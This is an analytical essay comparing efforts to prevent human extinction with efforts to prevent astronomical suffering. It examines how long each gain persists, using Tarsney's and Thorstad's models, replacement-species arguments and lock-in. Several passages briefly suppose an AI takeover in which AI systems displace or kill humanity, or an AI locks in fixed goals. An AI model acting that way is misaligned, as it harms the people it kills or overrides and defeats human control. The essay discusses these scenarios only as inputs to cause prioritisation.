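# Why preventing astronomical suffering depends on lasting change more than preventing extinction does

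## Two arguments for acting early, and what each needs to last

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, where "far" can mean anything from a century to billions of years ahead. Much of its practical interest comes from the claim that a small effort now can have enormous effects if it changes something that goes on mattering for a very long time. Philosophers and researchers have made this claim about two dangers, human extinction and a future in which civilisation survives, grows, and comes to contain suffering on an unprecedented scale.

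Extinction risk is the risk that human-originating civilisation ends permanently. An AI takeover need not be an extinction in this sense, because if AI systems displaced humanity and carried on building, a civilisation that humans started would still exist, however grim we might find it.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research organisation that works on these dangers), gives several examples. A civilisation might settle many star systems and run its economy on digital minds, computer programs that do the planning and research. Philosophers dispute whether such minds can suffer. If they can, and the people in charge see no reason to make the effort to design them not to, astronomical numbers of beings would live in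 misery as a by-product of someone else's goals. Factory farming is a partial precedent. Farmers did not set out to produce suffering, yet people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and the yearly number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. Other s-risks involve deliberate harm, for example by a sadistic ruler with secure control of advanced technology.

Reducing one danger can increase the other, since an extinct civilisation runs no such economy. Thornley notes in *Summary*, a plain-language digest of the main argument about extinction, that someone who expects humanity's long survival to be bad on balance might judge near-term extinction the lesser evil. How long a gain lasts is a separate question from which outcome is worse, and it arises whichever danger one fears more.

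Leverage is how much a small effort made now can change the expected value of the far future. Expected value is the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Leverage depends on how much the effort shifts the probabilities, how much better one future is than the other at any given time, and how long that difference lasts. The dispute is mostly about how long it lasts.

### How preventing extinction escapes fading

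Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest statement of the extinction argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They start with the size of the future. If humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with ten billion lives per century, there are 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives to come. Their main estimate is 10^24, because they estimate the expected number of lives rather than the most likely number, and a few very large possibilities dominate an average. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years adds a hundred times the Earthbound figure.

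This is also the weakest part of the argument, as they more or less concede. They worry that the result might depend entirely on "tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios", so they rerun their calculations with the Earthbound figure too.

A vast future matters to our choices only if we can affect it predictably. An action's effect washes out if it fades until the future is what it would have been anyway. Greaves and MacAskill's "washing-out hypothesis" is that the expected difference between one action and another shrinks with time, fast enough that near-term effects usually matter most. They accept the hypothesis for some decisions. Hutchinson (2026) goes further in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* and thinks that our actions tend very strongly to wash out, often within a few years.

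The hypothesis is about the effects we can expect. The actual effects of most actions probably never disappear. Delaying a train, for example, changes who meets whom, and so who is alive a thousand years later. But nobody can predict whether those changes will be good or bad, so they add nothing to the expected value of delaying the train.

To show how an action's effects could last, Greaves and MacAskill picture every state the world could be in at a single moment as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region where the path, once it enters, stays for an extremely long time in expectation. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither yet but may soon settle into one. If we do something now that changes the odds of which one it enters, the effect will not fade quickly, because the world will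 tend to stay in whichever region it enters.

Extinction is about as persistent as a state can be, since the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. Greaves and MacAskill say that survival is persistent too, because humanity's expected future is so long despite the risks we face. If people's lives are on average well worth living, which the argument must assume here, then shifting even a little probability from extinction to survival does a great deal of good. On the Earthbound estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving a million lives.

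In their asteroid example, the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across will hit Earth in the next hundred years is roughly 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that advance warning would let us cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying these gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 300 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. With 10^24 expected lives at stake, each $100 buys about 300,000 additional lives, compared with 0.025 lives for the same money spent on malaria nets. With 10^14 lives at stake, it buys only 0.00003, far fewer than the nets save.

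So the conclusion depends heavily on how long and how large the future will be if we survive. The argument also fits survival awkwardly, because it requires a world that is not yet in either persistent state, and humanity already exists. Finding an asteroid helps civilisation stay in its current state, which it could still leave next century for some other reason, rather than moving it into a new and safer one. Survival counts as persistent because of an estimate of how long we will last, and that estimate already accounts for the later risks.

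Greaves and MacAskill extend the argument beyond extinction to artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain). They reason that a world controlled by such a system could keep its character, for better or worse, for as long as civilisation exists. The argument about suffering starts from this possibility.

### Two routes against suffering risks

DiGiovanni begins from an objection that philosophers call cluelessness. The far future depends on so many things we cannot foresee that we may be unable to tell which actions help. Hoping that a small improvement now will compound over the centuries does not answer this objection, because unpredictable events might stop the process or make it harmful.

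The reply takes its structure from Greaves and MacAskill. S-risks may be more likely in some persistent states of the world than in others. If the world could soon enter an especially dangerous state, and some intervention makes a safer one more likely, then people today need to predict only the relatively near-term events that affect which state it enters, not every consequence over a million years. DiGiovanni's leading candidate for such an event is the arrival of an AI able to outcompete its rivals and keep its goals fixed. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may be very hard to identify the dangerous states or to stop a gradual drift into one of them.

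The other route is to put later generations in a better position to act. People closer to an s-risk will know far more about it than we do, so we could try to leave them the norms, institutions and knowledge they would need to prevent it, such as a norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This requires much less foresight about the catastrophe itself. But we would still have to identify what would help later people rather than hinder them, and whatever we leave has to survive until it is needed. The norm, for example, would have to be remembered when the digital economy arrives.

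Either way, DiGiovanni holds that an effective intervention must prevent some precondition for s-risks that is contingent, meaning that it depends on what happens in the near term. The change must also be persistent, meaning that it isn't easily reversed.

Looking for moments of lock-in is one way to meet the needs of both arguments. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), lock-in means that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or enters the "basin of attraction" of such a state and will eventually end up there. This is stronger than persistence, since a persistent state might last a million years and then end. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a looser definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in when uncertainty about its long-run outcome shrinks sharply. Nothing in particular has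 to stay the same on this definition. For example, a country might become the dominant power and then change its government many times, but its rise could still have ruled out most of the futures that were possible before.

The looser definition matters for s-risks because, under it, an early action can have lasting effects even if every law and institution it produced eventually disappears.

### The alleged asymmetry

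In its strongest form, the argument for treating the two dangers differently is that extinction is permanent, so a single act that prevents it changes the whole future. By contrast, people in every later century have to keep upholding a safeguard against cruelty, and once they stop, the world drifts back to where it would have been anyway. Early work on s-risks therefore has to assume that the values or safeguards behind the gain will last, which early work on extinction does not.

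Hutchinson is drawn to this view, although that essay compares extinction with extreme concentrations of power rather than with s-risks. Saving humanity in the next decade seems to affect the future indefinitely, while it seems extremely hard for anything else we do to have predictable effects trillions of years from now. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the general version "persistence skepticism", the view that even world wars and global dictatorships eventually stop mattering in expectation and only the end of civilisation does not. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this view, rating lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. That rating is a judgment about technologies that do not exist yet, and a sceptic could reasonably disagree.

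The comparison is a bit uneven, though, because it contrasts the permanence of the bad outcome in the extinction case with the fragility of the good outcome in the suffering case. A fair comparison would match survival with a world that has good safeguards, and extinction with a cruel order that nobody can overturn.

Whether a gain against extinction lasts may depend on what comes later. Hutchinson doubts that it always lasts: if humanity were saved this decade and died out a few decades afterwards, the later extinction would cancel the effect of the rescue. Ben Millwood, commenting on the essay, argues that preventing an extinction has a massive long-run effect only if the risk is high now and later falls permanently to a very low level. Otherwise the rescue only postpones extinction. Forethought questions whether the cosmos would stay empty without us. If humans died out and most other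 mammals did not, its essay puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, and it gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our region even if no such species arose. Assuming that these replacements would be about as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth something like 75% less than it first appears. These are one writer's rough guesses, but if they are even roughly right, it is too strong to say that a gain against extinction lasts whatever comes later.

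A gain against suffering may also not always need fixed values. A norm works only while people keep accepting it, but some safeguards may have to work only once. If a would-be tyrant fails to seize power at the one moment when technology would have made his rule permanent, later generations can change their values without undoing that gain. They could still produce a tyrant of their own, so even this gain depends partly on later events. Survival appeals to its defenders for a similar reason, since they argue that a living civilisation can at least correct its mistakes.

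Even if the asymmetry is real, it may not matter much. If work to prevent astronomical suffering achieves nothing unless an extra assumption is true, and that assumption has a one-in-three chance of being true, the work's expected value falls to a third. That would decide the choice for a donor who thought the two causes about equally good, but make little difference to one who already thought one of them ten times better. If extinction work needs its own assumption about later risks, the asymmetry is smaller still.

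Most of this depends on three rates, each a chance per century. The extinction rate, h, is the chance that civilisation ends. It reduces both kinds of gain, because once civilisation ends, there are no survivors and no digital workers to protect.

The lapse rate, a, is the chance that a world with good safeguards loses them, as when a later government repeals the law that protects those workers. People usually mean this rate when they say that values don't last.

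The catch-up rate, b, which is easier to overlook, is the chance that a world without the safeguards acquires them anyway. If the law was going to pass two centuries later anyway, an early campaigner has won the workers only two centuries of protection, even if nobody ever repeals the law. DiGiovanni uses this kind of reasoning to argue that reducing familiar sources of suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease, is less urgent than preventing events that would lock suffering in, because future people will probably be both willing and able to get rid of the familiar sources. Under a cruel regime that nobody can ever remove, b is almost zero. Preventing such a regime doesn't settle the lapse rate, because the world that escaped it may or may not be good at keeping its own safeguards.

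## Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone

Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on either public health programmes in poor countries or research on how to stop a new pathogen from killing everyone. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney uses this choice to work out how fast the research's effect on the far future can fade before the research stops being worth funding. He assumes that the foundation wants to maximise the expected total welfare of everyone, whenever they live. He deliberately makes most of his other assumptions unfavourable to the research.

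In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements, the cheapest way it had found to save lives, saved one life for about $3,000, so the $1 million public health grant would save roughly 333 people. Tarsney counts 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by how healthy they are) for each person saved, for a total of about 10,000. The research has to produce more value than that to be the better grant.

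He gives the research no credit for anything it does in the next thousand years, and counts only how much it raises the chance that civilisation still exists in the year 3022. He supposes that if humanity worked on nothing but its own survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would supply 10^16 hours of work in that time. The grant hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. So it raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, which is 2 × 10^-14, or 1 in 50 trillion.

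Tarsney thinks this figure is almost certainly far too pessimistic, because early money should do more good than late money and the first researchers on a neglected problem should achieve more than the billionth. Other people's estimates imply a figure between 6 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10 for $1 million of biosecurity spending, and about 10^-7 for work on extinction risk generally. The benefit is proportional to this figure, so using the highest estimate would make the research five million times as valuable.

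### How later events cancel the gain

Let S be the state of the world that the research is meant to secure. In Tarsney's example, S means that an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere in the accessible universe, the region we could reach from Earth without travelling faster than light. If the research works, the world is in S in the year 3022, when the region would otherwise have contained no such civilisation, and the gain lasts as long as that difference does.

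Two kinds of event can end the difference the research makes. A negative nullifying event, such as a war or another pathogen, destroys the civilisation that the research saved. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would have been none, because another species on Earth evolves high intelligence or because aliens arrive. If the research stops the plague but a war kills everyone in the year 50,000, the world is empty from then on, just as it would have been if the research had failed. If the research fails but the descendants of some other mammal build cities fifty million years from now, the world contains a civilisation from then on, just as it would have if the research had succeeded. Either way, it no longer matters after that date whether the plague happened, so preventing it does good only up to then.

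Tarsney calls these events "exogenous", meaning only that the foundation's choice doesn't affect whether they happen. The term is slightly misleading, since a civilisation may well bring the war on itself.

Suppose nullifying events happen at a constant expected rate of r per year. The probability that none has happened by year t is then e^(−rt), and we multiply the benefit in each year by that probability. If r is 1 in 10,000, the research has a 99% chance of still making a difference after a century, 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.005% after 100,000 years.

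This has the same mathematical form as the discount rate economists apply to future money, but Tarsney doesn't think future people count for less. He values a happy life in the year one million as much as one today, but the grant is very unlikely to still affect whether that life exists.

The rate r is the chance per year that a surviving civilisation ends (the extinction rate h, measured per year) plus the chance per year that a replacement fills an empty world (which corresponds to the catch-up rate b). Both matter equally in the formula, although people who argue about extinction usually discuss only h. Tarsney holds r constant from the year 3022 onwards, which is a cautious choice if, as some expect, the risk of extinction falls over time.

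### A civilisation that stays on Earth

In Tarsney's "steady state" model nobody ever settles another star, and civilisation produces the same value every year:

EV(L) = p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

EV(L) is the expected value of the long-term option, p is the change in probability of 2 × 10^-14, and vₑ is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth. Tarsney sets vₑ at 6 billion QALYs, as though six billion people were each living a healthy year. T is the date when the Earth might become uninhabitable as the sun brightens, 500 million years from now. Unless r is so small that this deadline matters, the integral is very close to 1/r, so the formula reduces to:

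EV(L) ≈ p × vₑ / r

If we halve the rate of nullifying events, the gain lasts twice as long on average and is worth twice as much.

Multiplying p by vₑ gives 0.00012 QALYs, or about one hour of healthy life, for each year that the gain lasts. To match the public health grant's 10,000 QALYs, the gain has to last about 83 million years on average. The research therefore does more good than the grant only if r is below about 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney reasonably calls this threshold extremely demanding. Even if nothing could ever cancel the gain, the research would be worth only 60,000 QALYs by the time the Earth became uninhabitable, six times as much as the grant.

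But the threshold depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million buys a 1 in 10 billion reduction in risk, and a future solar system supports a hundred times as much value as the Earth does now, the research is the better choice whenever r is below about 0.006 a year, equivalent to a 45% chance of a nullifying event each century.

### A civilisation that spreads

In the "cubic growth" model, civilisation begins to settle other stars in the year 3022 and expands in every direction at a steady speed:

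EV(L) = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(st)] e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

In the new terms, vₛ is the value per year of one settled star, s is the speed of expansion, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers have covered by year t. Tarsney sets s at a tenth of the speed of light. He assumes that the average star supports 300 million people living happy lives much like ours. This number is modest because most stars are small red dwarfs and many have no planet like the Earth. The end date T is now 10^14 years away, when the last stars burn out.

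Settlers who have travelled for twice as long have filled a sphere eight times as large. Within 130,000 light years, a distance that takes in essentially all of the Milky Way, Tarsney spreads the galaxy's 200 billion stars evenly, which gives a density d of 2.2 × 10^-5 stars per cubic light year. While the settlers are still inside that sphere, n(st) equals (4/3)π × d × s³t³. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴, so the value of the research is approximately:

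EV(L) ≈ p × [vₑ / r + 8π × vₛ × d × s³ / r⁴]

The first term is the Earth's contribution and behaves as before. The second grows with the fourth power of 1/r. Halving r multiplies it by sixteen, because the gain lasts twice as long on average and a civilisation at twice the age has eight times as many stars. With r at 1 in 10,000 a year, the Earth contributes about 1.2 QALYs to the value of the grant and the other stars about 33,000.

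The table gives Tarsney's results in QALYs for the two models. The research needs more than 10,000 to win.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 470 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,200 | 14.5 trillion |
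| 1 in 100 million | 11,900 | 4.5 quadrillion |

The fourth-power rule fails when r is high, because the gain usually ends before the settlers have got far and almost all the value comes from the Earth. It also fails when r is around 1 in a million, because the settlers leave the Milky Way after 1.3 million years and enter space with far fewer stars. Cutting r from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million multiplies the value by only about thirty. The value grows steeply again once r is low enough for most of it to come from other galaxies.

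In this model the research wins if r is below about 0.000135 a year, which is one event every 7,400 years on average, or a 1.3% chance per century. Tarsney thinks r might plausibly be that high in the long run, though towards the top of the plausible range. The most pessimistic estimate of present risk he found in the academic literature, Martin Rees's even odds that humanity survives the century, implies about 0.0069 a year, some fifty times the threshold. Most of the other estimates he found imply at least 0.0001. So even here the research wins only if the risk a thousand years from now is lower than many people think today's risk is, or close to the bottom of the published range.

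Even when the research has the higher expected value, most of that value may arrive fairly early by astronomical standards. With r at 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit per year peaks after about 300,000 years, and 99% of the total arrives within about a million. Tarsney suggests that if rates like this are typical, we should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

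### Winning on a long shot

Each calculation so far uses a single value of r, but nobody knows r, and averaging over our uncertainty strongly favours the research. Suppose we think r is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The research is worth 470 billion QALYs at the lower rate, so its expected value is about half that, 235 billion. Averaging the rates instead of the outcomes would give an r of about 1 in 200, at which the research is worth only a few hundredths of a QALY. If the gain has already lasted a very long time, that is evidence that r is low, so the discount rate we should apply to the remote future falls towards the lowest rate we consider possible.

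Tarsney uses this to show that even a pessimist could favour the research. Suppose someone gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation ever spreads to other stars and, if it does, only a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as 1 in a million. Even ignoring every other possibility, the research is worth about 474,000 QALYs to this person, 47 times as much as the public health grant. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that future people surround stars with computers running 10^25 happy simulated lives each raises the figure above a quadrillion.

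He is uneasy about this result, and I think most readers will be too. The grant has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making any difference to the far future, and most of its value depends on further unlikely assumptions about the size and stability of that future. He says the research's whole advantage might depend on a combination of circumstances with a probability of 10^-18 or less. Many philosophers suspect that expected value is a bad guide to gambles like this, and they call a willingness to follow it even here "fanaticism". One rough test is to ignore the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how large that probability must be before the ranking changes. On the pessimistic inputs, we'd have to ignore almost nothing. On optimistic ones, where $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million and large-scale settlement is more likely than not, we might have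 to ignore outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 100 million or more.

Part of this worry comes from the size of the donor. One foundation's $1 million is a small share of the world's effort, and a small share of almost any large project has a tiny chance of being decisive. Tarsney starts from the assumption that humanity as a whole could improve its chance of survival by at least one percentage point, and few people would call it fanatical to want that. This argument doesn't support the assumptions about star settlement, though. Someone who gives those no weight is left with the Earthbound model and its much stricter threshold, unless they raise the other inputs. One anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper put the chance of the most extravagant assumptions as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this was overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't settle it.

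### Why extinction fits the model so well

The research does well in these models only when r is tiny, which means that both states of the world have to last. Extinction meets this condition better than almost anything else people try to prevent. When a parliament repeals a good law, people who remember it may campaign for it, and a later parliament can pass it again. After an extinction, no people are left to reverse it, so any recovery has to come from a different species or a different planet.

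Later generations can change their religion, government and moral beliefs without cancelling the gain from survival, since S requires only that some civilisation exists. The calculation therefore includes no lapse rate, and only a later extinction can take the saved world out of S.

Tarsney says that changes to institutions or social values are relatively easy to undo, or to achieve later if we fail now, so their r may be significantly higher than the r for extinction. Under the fourth-power rule, this difference matters far more if civilisation expands into space. If r were ten times higher for a reform than for survival, and the two gains were otherwise equally large, the reform would be worth a tenth as much as survival if civilisation stayed on Earth, and as little as a ten-thousandth as much if it spread through the galaxy.

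However, a reform and a rescue share the risk that civilisation ends. Suppose that risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that a reform also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of somebody undoing it. The reform's total rate is then only 10% higher than the rescue's. Even with the ratio of the rates raised to the fourth power, the reform keeps about 68% of the value it would have if it were as durable as survival. The ten-thousandfold penalty arises only when the lapse rate is much larger than the background risk of extinction. The fragility of values therefore matters less if one expects a higher risk of extinction in the far future.

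All of this also assumes that a surviving civilisation stays better than an empty universe, a point that Tarsney flags as a possible weakness.

### Who would come after us

After human extinction, another species capable of building a civilization might evolve and undo some of the long-term effect, and this may be likely enough to matter. William MacAskill raises the possibility early in his essay for Forethought, before his main argument that new technologies could make other changes last about as long as extinction does. A pandemic is about the worst example for anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely lasting, because a pathogen that kills every human may leave most other mammals alive, with hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

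If we round MacAskill's odds for a successor species and for aliens to one half each, the region stays permanently empty in only a quarter of the cases where humans die out. In the other three quarters, preventing the pandemic only changes who lives there. If the newcomers would be as good as we would have been, on average, those cases add little to the value of preventing the pandemic, which is how MacAskill gets his example of a 75% cut.

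This calculation leaves out the waiting time. A 50% chance that a new civilisation arises within 500 million years corresponds to a steady rate of about 1.4 in a billion per year. If we put that rate into Tarsney's Earthbound model and assume no other risks, the value of the research falls by 28%, from 60,000 QALYs to about 43,000. The fall is smaller than 50% because a new civilisation would usually take many millions of years to arise, and humanity's survival would still make a difference during that time. If civilisation faces even a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, the possibility of a replacement makes almost no difference, because the survivors would probably die out long before it appeared.

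So the replacement objection is strongest against people who expect a surviving civilisation to last for billions or trillions of years. On that scale a gap of 200 million years is short, and MacAskill's 75% is a fair estimate if his probabilities are right. But these people also place the highest value on preventing extinction, and a quarter of that value is still astronomical. The objection rarely shows that work on pandemics is a bad use of money, but it does reduce that work's advantage over other ways of improving the far future.

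Tarsney's cubic model, if anything, undervalues the research here, because it treats the gain as ending as soon as a replacement appears. A new species on Earth would start with one planet, while human civilisation, had it survived, might by then have held billions of stars, so the new species would need a long time to catch up. Aliens who arrived from an already expanding civilisation would catch up faster.

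How likely another species is to take our place depends partly on how hard intelligence is to evolve, which is disputed. On the "hard-steps" model, our evolution required several transitions that would each typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. According to *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), such steps usually never happen, so intelligence will be rare even in favourable environments. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reject this model and propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that our ancestors had to wait for the Earth's surface to become suitable for them. If so, something like humanity may be a probable result of evolution on a planet like ours.

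The timing of our arrival is evidence of how many hard steps evolution had to get through. If there were n hard steps and evolution got through all of them, the model puts the last one, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the planet's habitable period. An intelligent species that appears four-fifths of the way through therefore suggests about four hard steps, and one that appears two-thirds of the way through suggests about two. If the Earth will stay habitable for longer than scientists had assumed, we arrived relatively earlier, and there were probably fewer hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) draws this conclusion, but notes that a single hard step could still be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare. A longer habitable period would also give a successor species more time to evolve.

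Much of this dispute matters less for a pandemic than it seems to, because the surviving mammals wouldn't have to repeat the origin of life or the evolution of complex cells. They would have to evolve from ordinary mammalian intelligence to ours. Tarsney points out that we have very little evidence about this transition. We know it happened once, but any species able to wonder about it must come from a lineage where it happened, so our existence may be weak evidence about the odds.

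The evidence about aliens is worse. Tarsney cites an analysis by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord in which plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He thinks it safe to assume that replacements of both kinds arrive at a combined rate of no more than 1 in a million a year. At that maximum rate, the research still comes out far ahead in the cubic model but far behind in the Earthbound model. He adds that the chance of a new intelligent species on Earth plausibly exceeds the Earthbound threshold of 0.000000012 a year on its own. That is a much stronger claim than MacAskill's "more than 50%", because a constant rate that high would make a successor more than 99% likely within 500 million years.

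### Quantity and quality

The objection also depends on what the replacements would be like. If they would be much better than we are, preventing our extinction could even be harmful in the long run, and if they would be much worse, the 75% is too large a reduction. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reviews the usual arguments and concludes that little progress has been made on them. In our favour, humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals, and if there are no objective moral truths, we are more likely than other civilisations to bring about what we value. On the other side, different civilisations may converge on similar goals, and a civilisation of sentient beings like us might cause more suffering than some others would. None of these arguments is quantified, and assuming that the replacements would be as good as we are mostly reflects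 our ignorance.

Once replacement is likely, the value of preventing a pandemic depends partly on how good the resulting future would be, and so does the choice of how to prevent one. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction that century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If extinction is worth nothing, refusing the government preserves 99% of the future's value on average and accepting it preserves 95%. If MacAskill's replacements are included, refusing preserves 99.75%, which further weakens the case for the world government.

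An AI takeover is a harder case if we consider only extinction. MacAskill expects that the AI systems would probably keep building a civilisation, so the world would still be in state S even if they had killed every human. In Tarsney's example, a grant that prevented the takeover would therefore have almost no value for the far future, however much it helped the people it saved. The takeover counts as a disaster for the far future only if we judge that a civilisation run by those systems would be worse than one run by humans.

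MacAskill suspects that most of his readers do judge this, and he objects only when it is inconsistent with their other views. Someone who says that we can predictably influence whether there is a future, but not how good it will be, has no long-term reason to work on preventing AI takeover. If they do judge AI rule, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also judge whether the United States or China should dominate the century.

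They might reply that all human futures resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a future run by machines. MacAskill answers that futures under human control probably vary enormously in value too. The reply still has some force, because a difference in kind may be easier to foresee than a difference in degree. But anyone who makes it already accepts that some gains in quality can last, and work against astronomical suffering depends on the same assumption.

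## Surviving one dangerous century among many

Stopping a pandemic saves civilisation from that pandemic only, and the dangers of the next century may still kill the survivors. Tarsney allowed for this by letting later events cancel the gain, but he decided separately how much risk his foundation could remove. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad looks at the two together. He argues that a high risk of extinction this century often makes preventing it less valuable, though most people would say the opposite, because if the danger persists, the people we save will not have much of a future.

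His opponents think both that the present risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on threats to humanity's future, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over about a century. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad rounds these figures to 20%.

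### What one century of safety is worth

Thorstad's starting point, the Simple Model, comes from Ord, and Thomas Adamczewski later wrote it up in more detail. It assumes that every century civilisation survives has the same value, v, and that the extinction rate, h, is the same in every century. (Thorstad writes r for this rate.) It also treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then:

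V = v × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v(1 − h)/h

The nth term in the brackets is the chance that civilisation survives n centuries. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to four. The whole future is then worth only four centuries like this one. If the risk stays at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and change nothing afterwards. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × h. If we do survive, we get this century, worth v, and then face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − h)/h. Together these come to v/h, so the gain is:

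f × h × v/h = f × v

The extinction rate cancels out. If the risk is 20% per century, removing it for this century adds a 20% chance of a future worth five centuries, which is worth one century. If the risk is 0.2%, removing it adds a 0.2% chance of a future worth 500 centuries, which is also worth one century. Whatever the risk, we can gain at most one century's worth of value by making this century safe.

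That value is large but not astronomical. If a century contains ten billion lives, reducing its extinction risk by a trillionth of its starting level, whatever that level is, saves a hundredth of a life in expectation. Lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

So far pessimism about the risk makes no difference, but it lowers the value of a cut if we compare equal absolute cuts. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 0.2% and only 0.005 centuries when it is 20%. This calculation uses Tarsney's formula for a civilisation that stays on Earth, with centuries in place of years.

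Which comparison is fairer depends on how much risk a given effort can remove. In this model, pessimism about risk raises the value of prevention only if the same effort removes a larger share of a high risk than of a low one. That could happen if the risk is high because nobody has yet taken the easy precautions. Even then, the total gain could not exceed the value of one century.

Assuming that the future improves strengthens the case for preventing extinction less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the multiples are 4.5 and 49,950. As in Tarsney's cubic model, faster growth makes prevention more valuable, but a high risk then reduces that value by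 more.

Thorstad also considers lasting precautions. An institution that removed all extinction risk for three centuries would be worth three centuries, after which people would face the same risk we do now. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and no existing proposal comes close to achieving such a cut. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every future century is worth 45 centuries.

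### If the danger passes

The standard reply is that later centuries won't be as dangerous as this one. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between learning how to destroy themselves and learning how to avoid it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in such a period, and extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we get through.

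Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and that the risk afterwards is a much lower rate, l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − h)^N] + f × h × (1 − h)^(N−1) × v(1 − l)/l

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always worth less than one century. The second part can be enormous. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of the safe future beyond it. The table shows Thorstad's results, as multiples of one century's value, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% a century.

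| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is large only in the lower left of the table, where the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should put a lot of effort into surviving it. If it lasts a year, they are almost certain to die whatever they do, and would be better off making their remaining days pleasant.

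In this version of the model, pessimism about risk can raise the value of prevention. A reader of Thorstad's forum post on the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out that a higher present risk increases the value of the safe future gained as long as h is below 1/N. At Ord's one in six, this holds if the dangerous period lasts less than six centuries. So someone who expects a short time of perils can consistently say that prevention matters more because the danger is great. They have to defend three claims, which are that the danger is great, that it will be short-lived, and that the future will be safe afterwards.

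This assumes that the risk falls and stays low, the condition Ben Millwood set in his comment on Hutchinson's essay. If the risk falls for two centuries and then climbs back to 20%, the result is again close to the Simple Model.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the working paper behind the forum post. In the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he says only that it is not well supported. His general worry is that pessimists blame the present danger on new technology, but future technology will be even more powerful, so it is unclear why the danger would fall.

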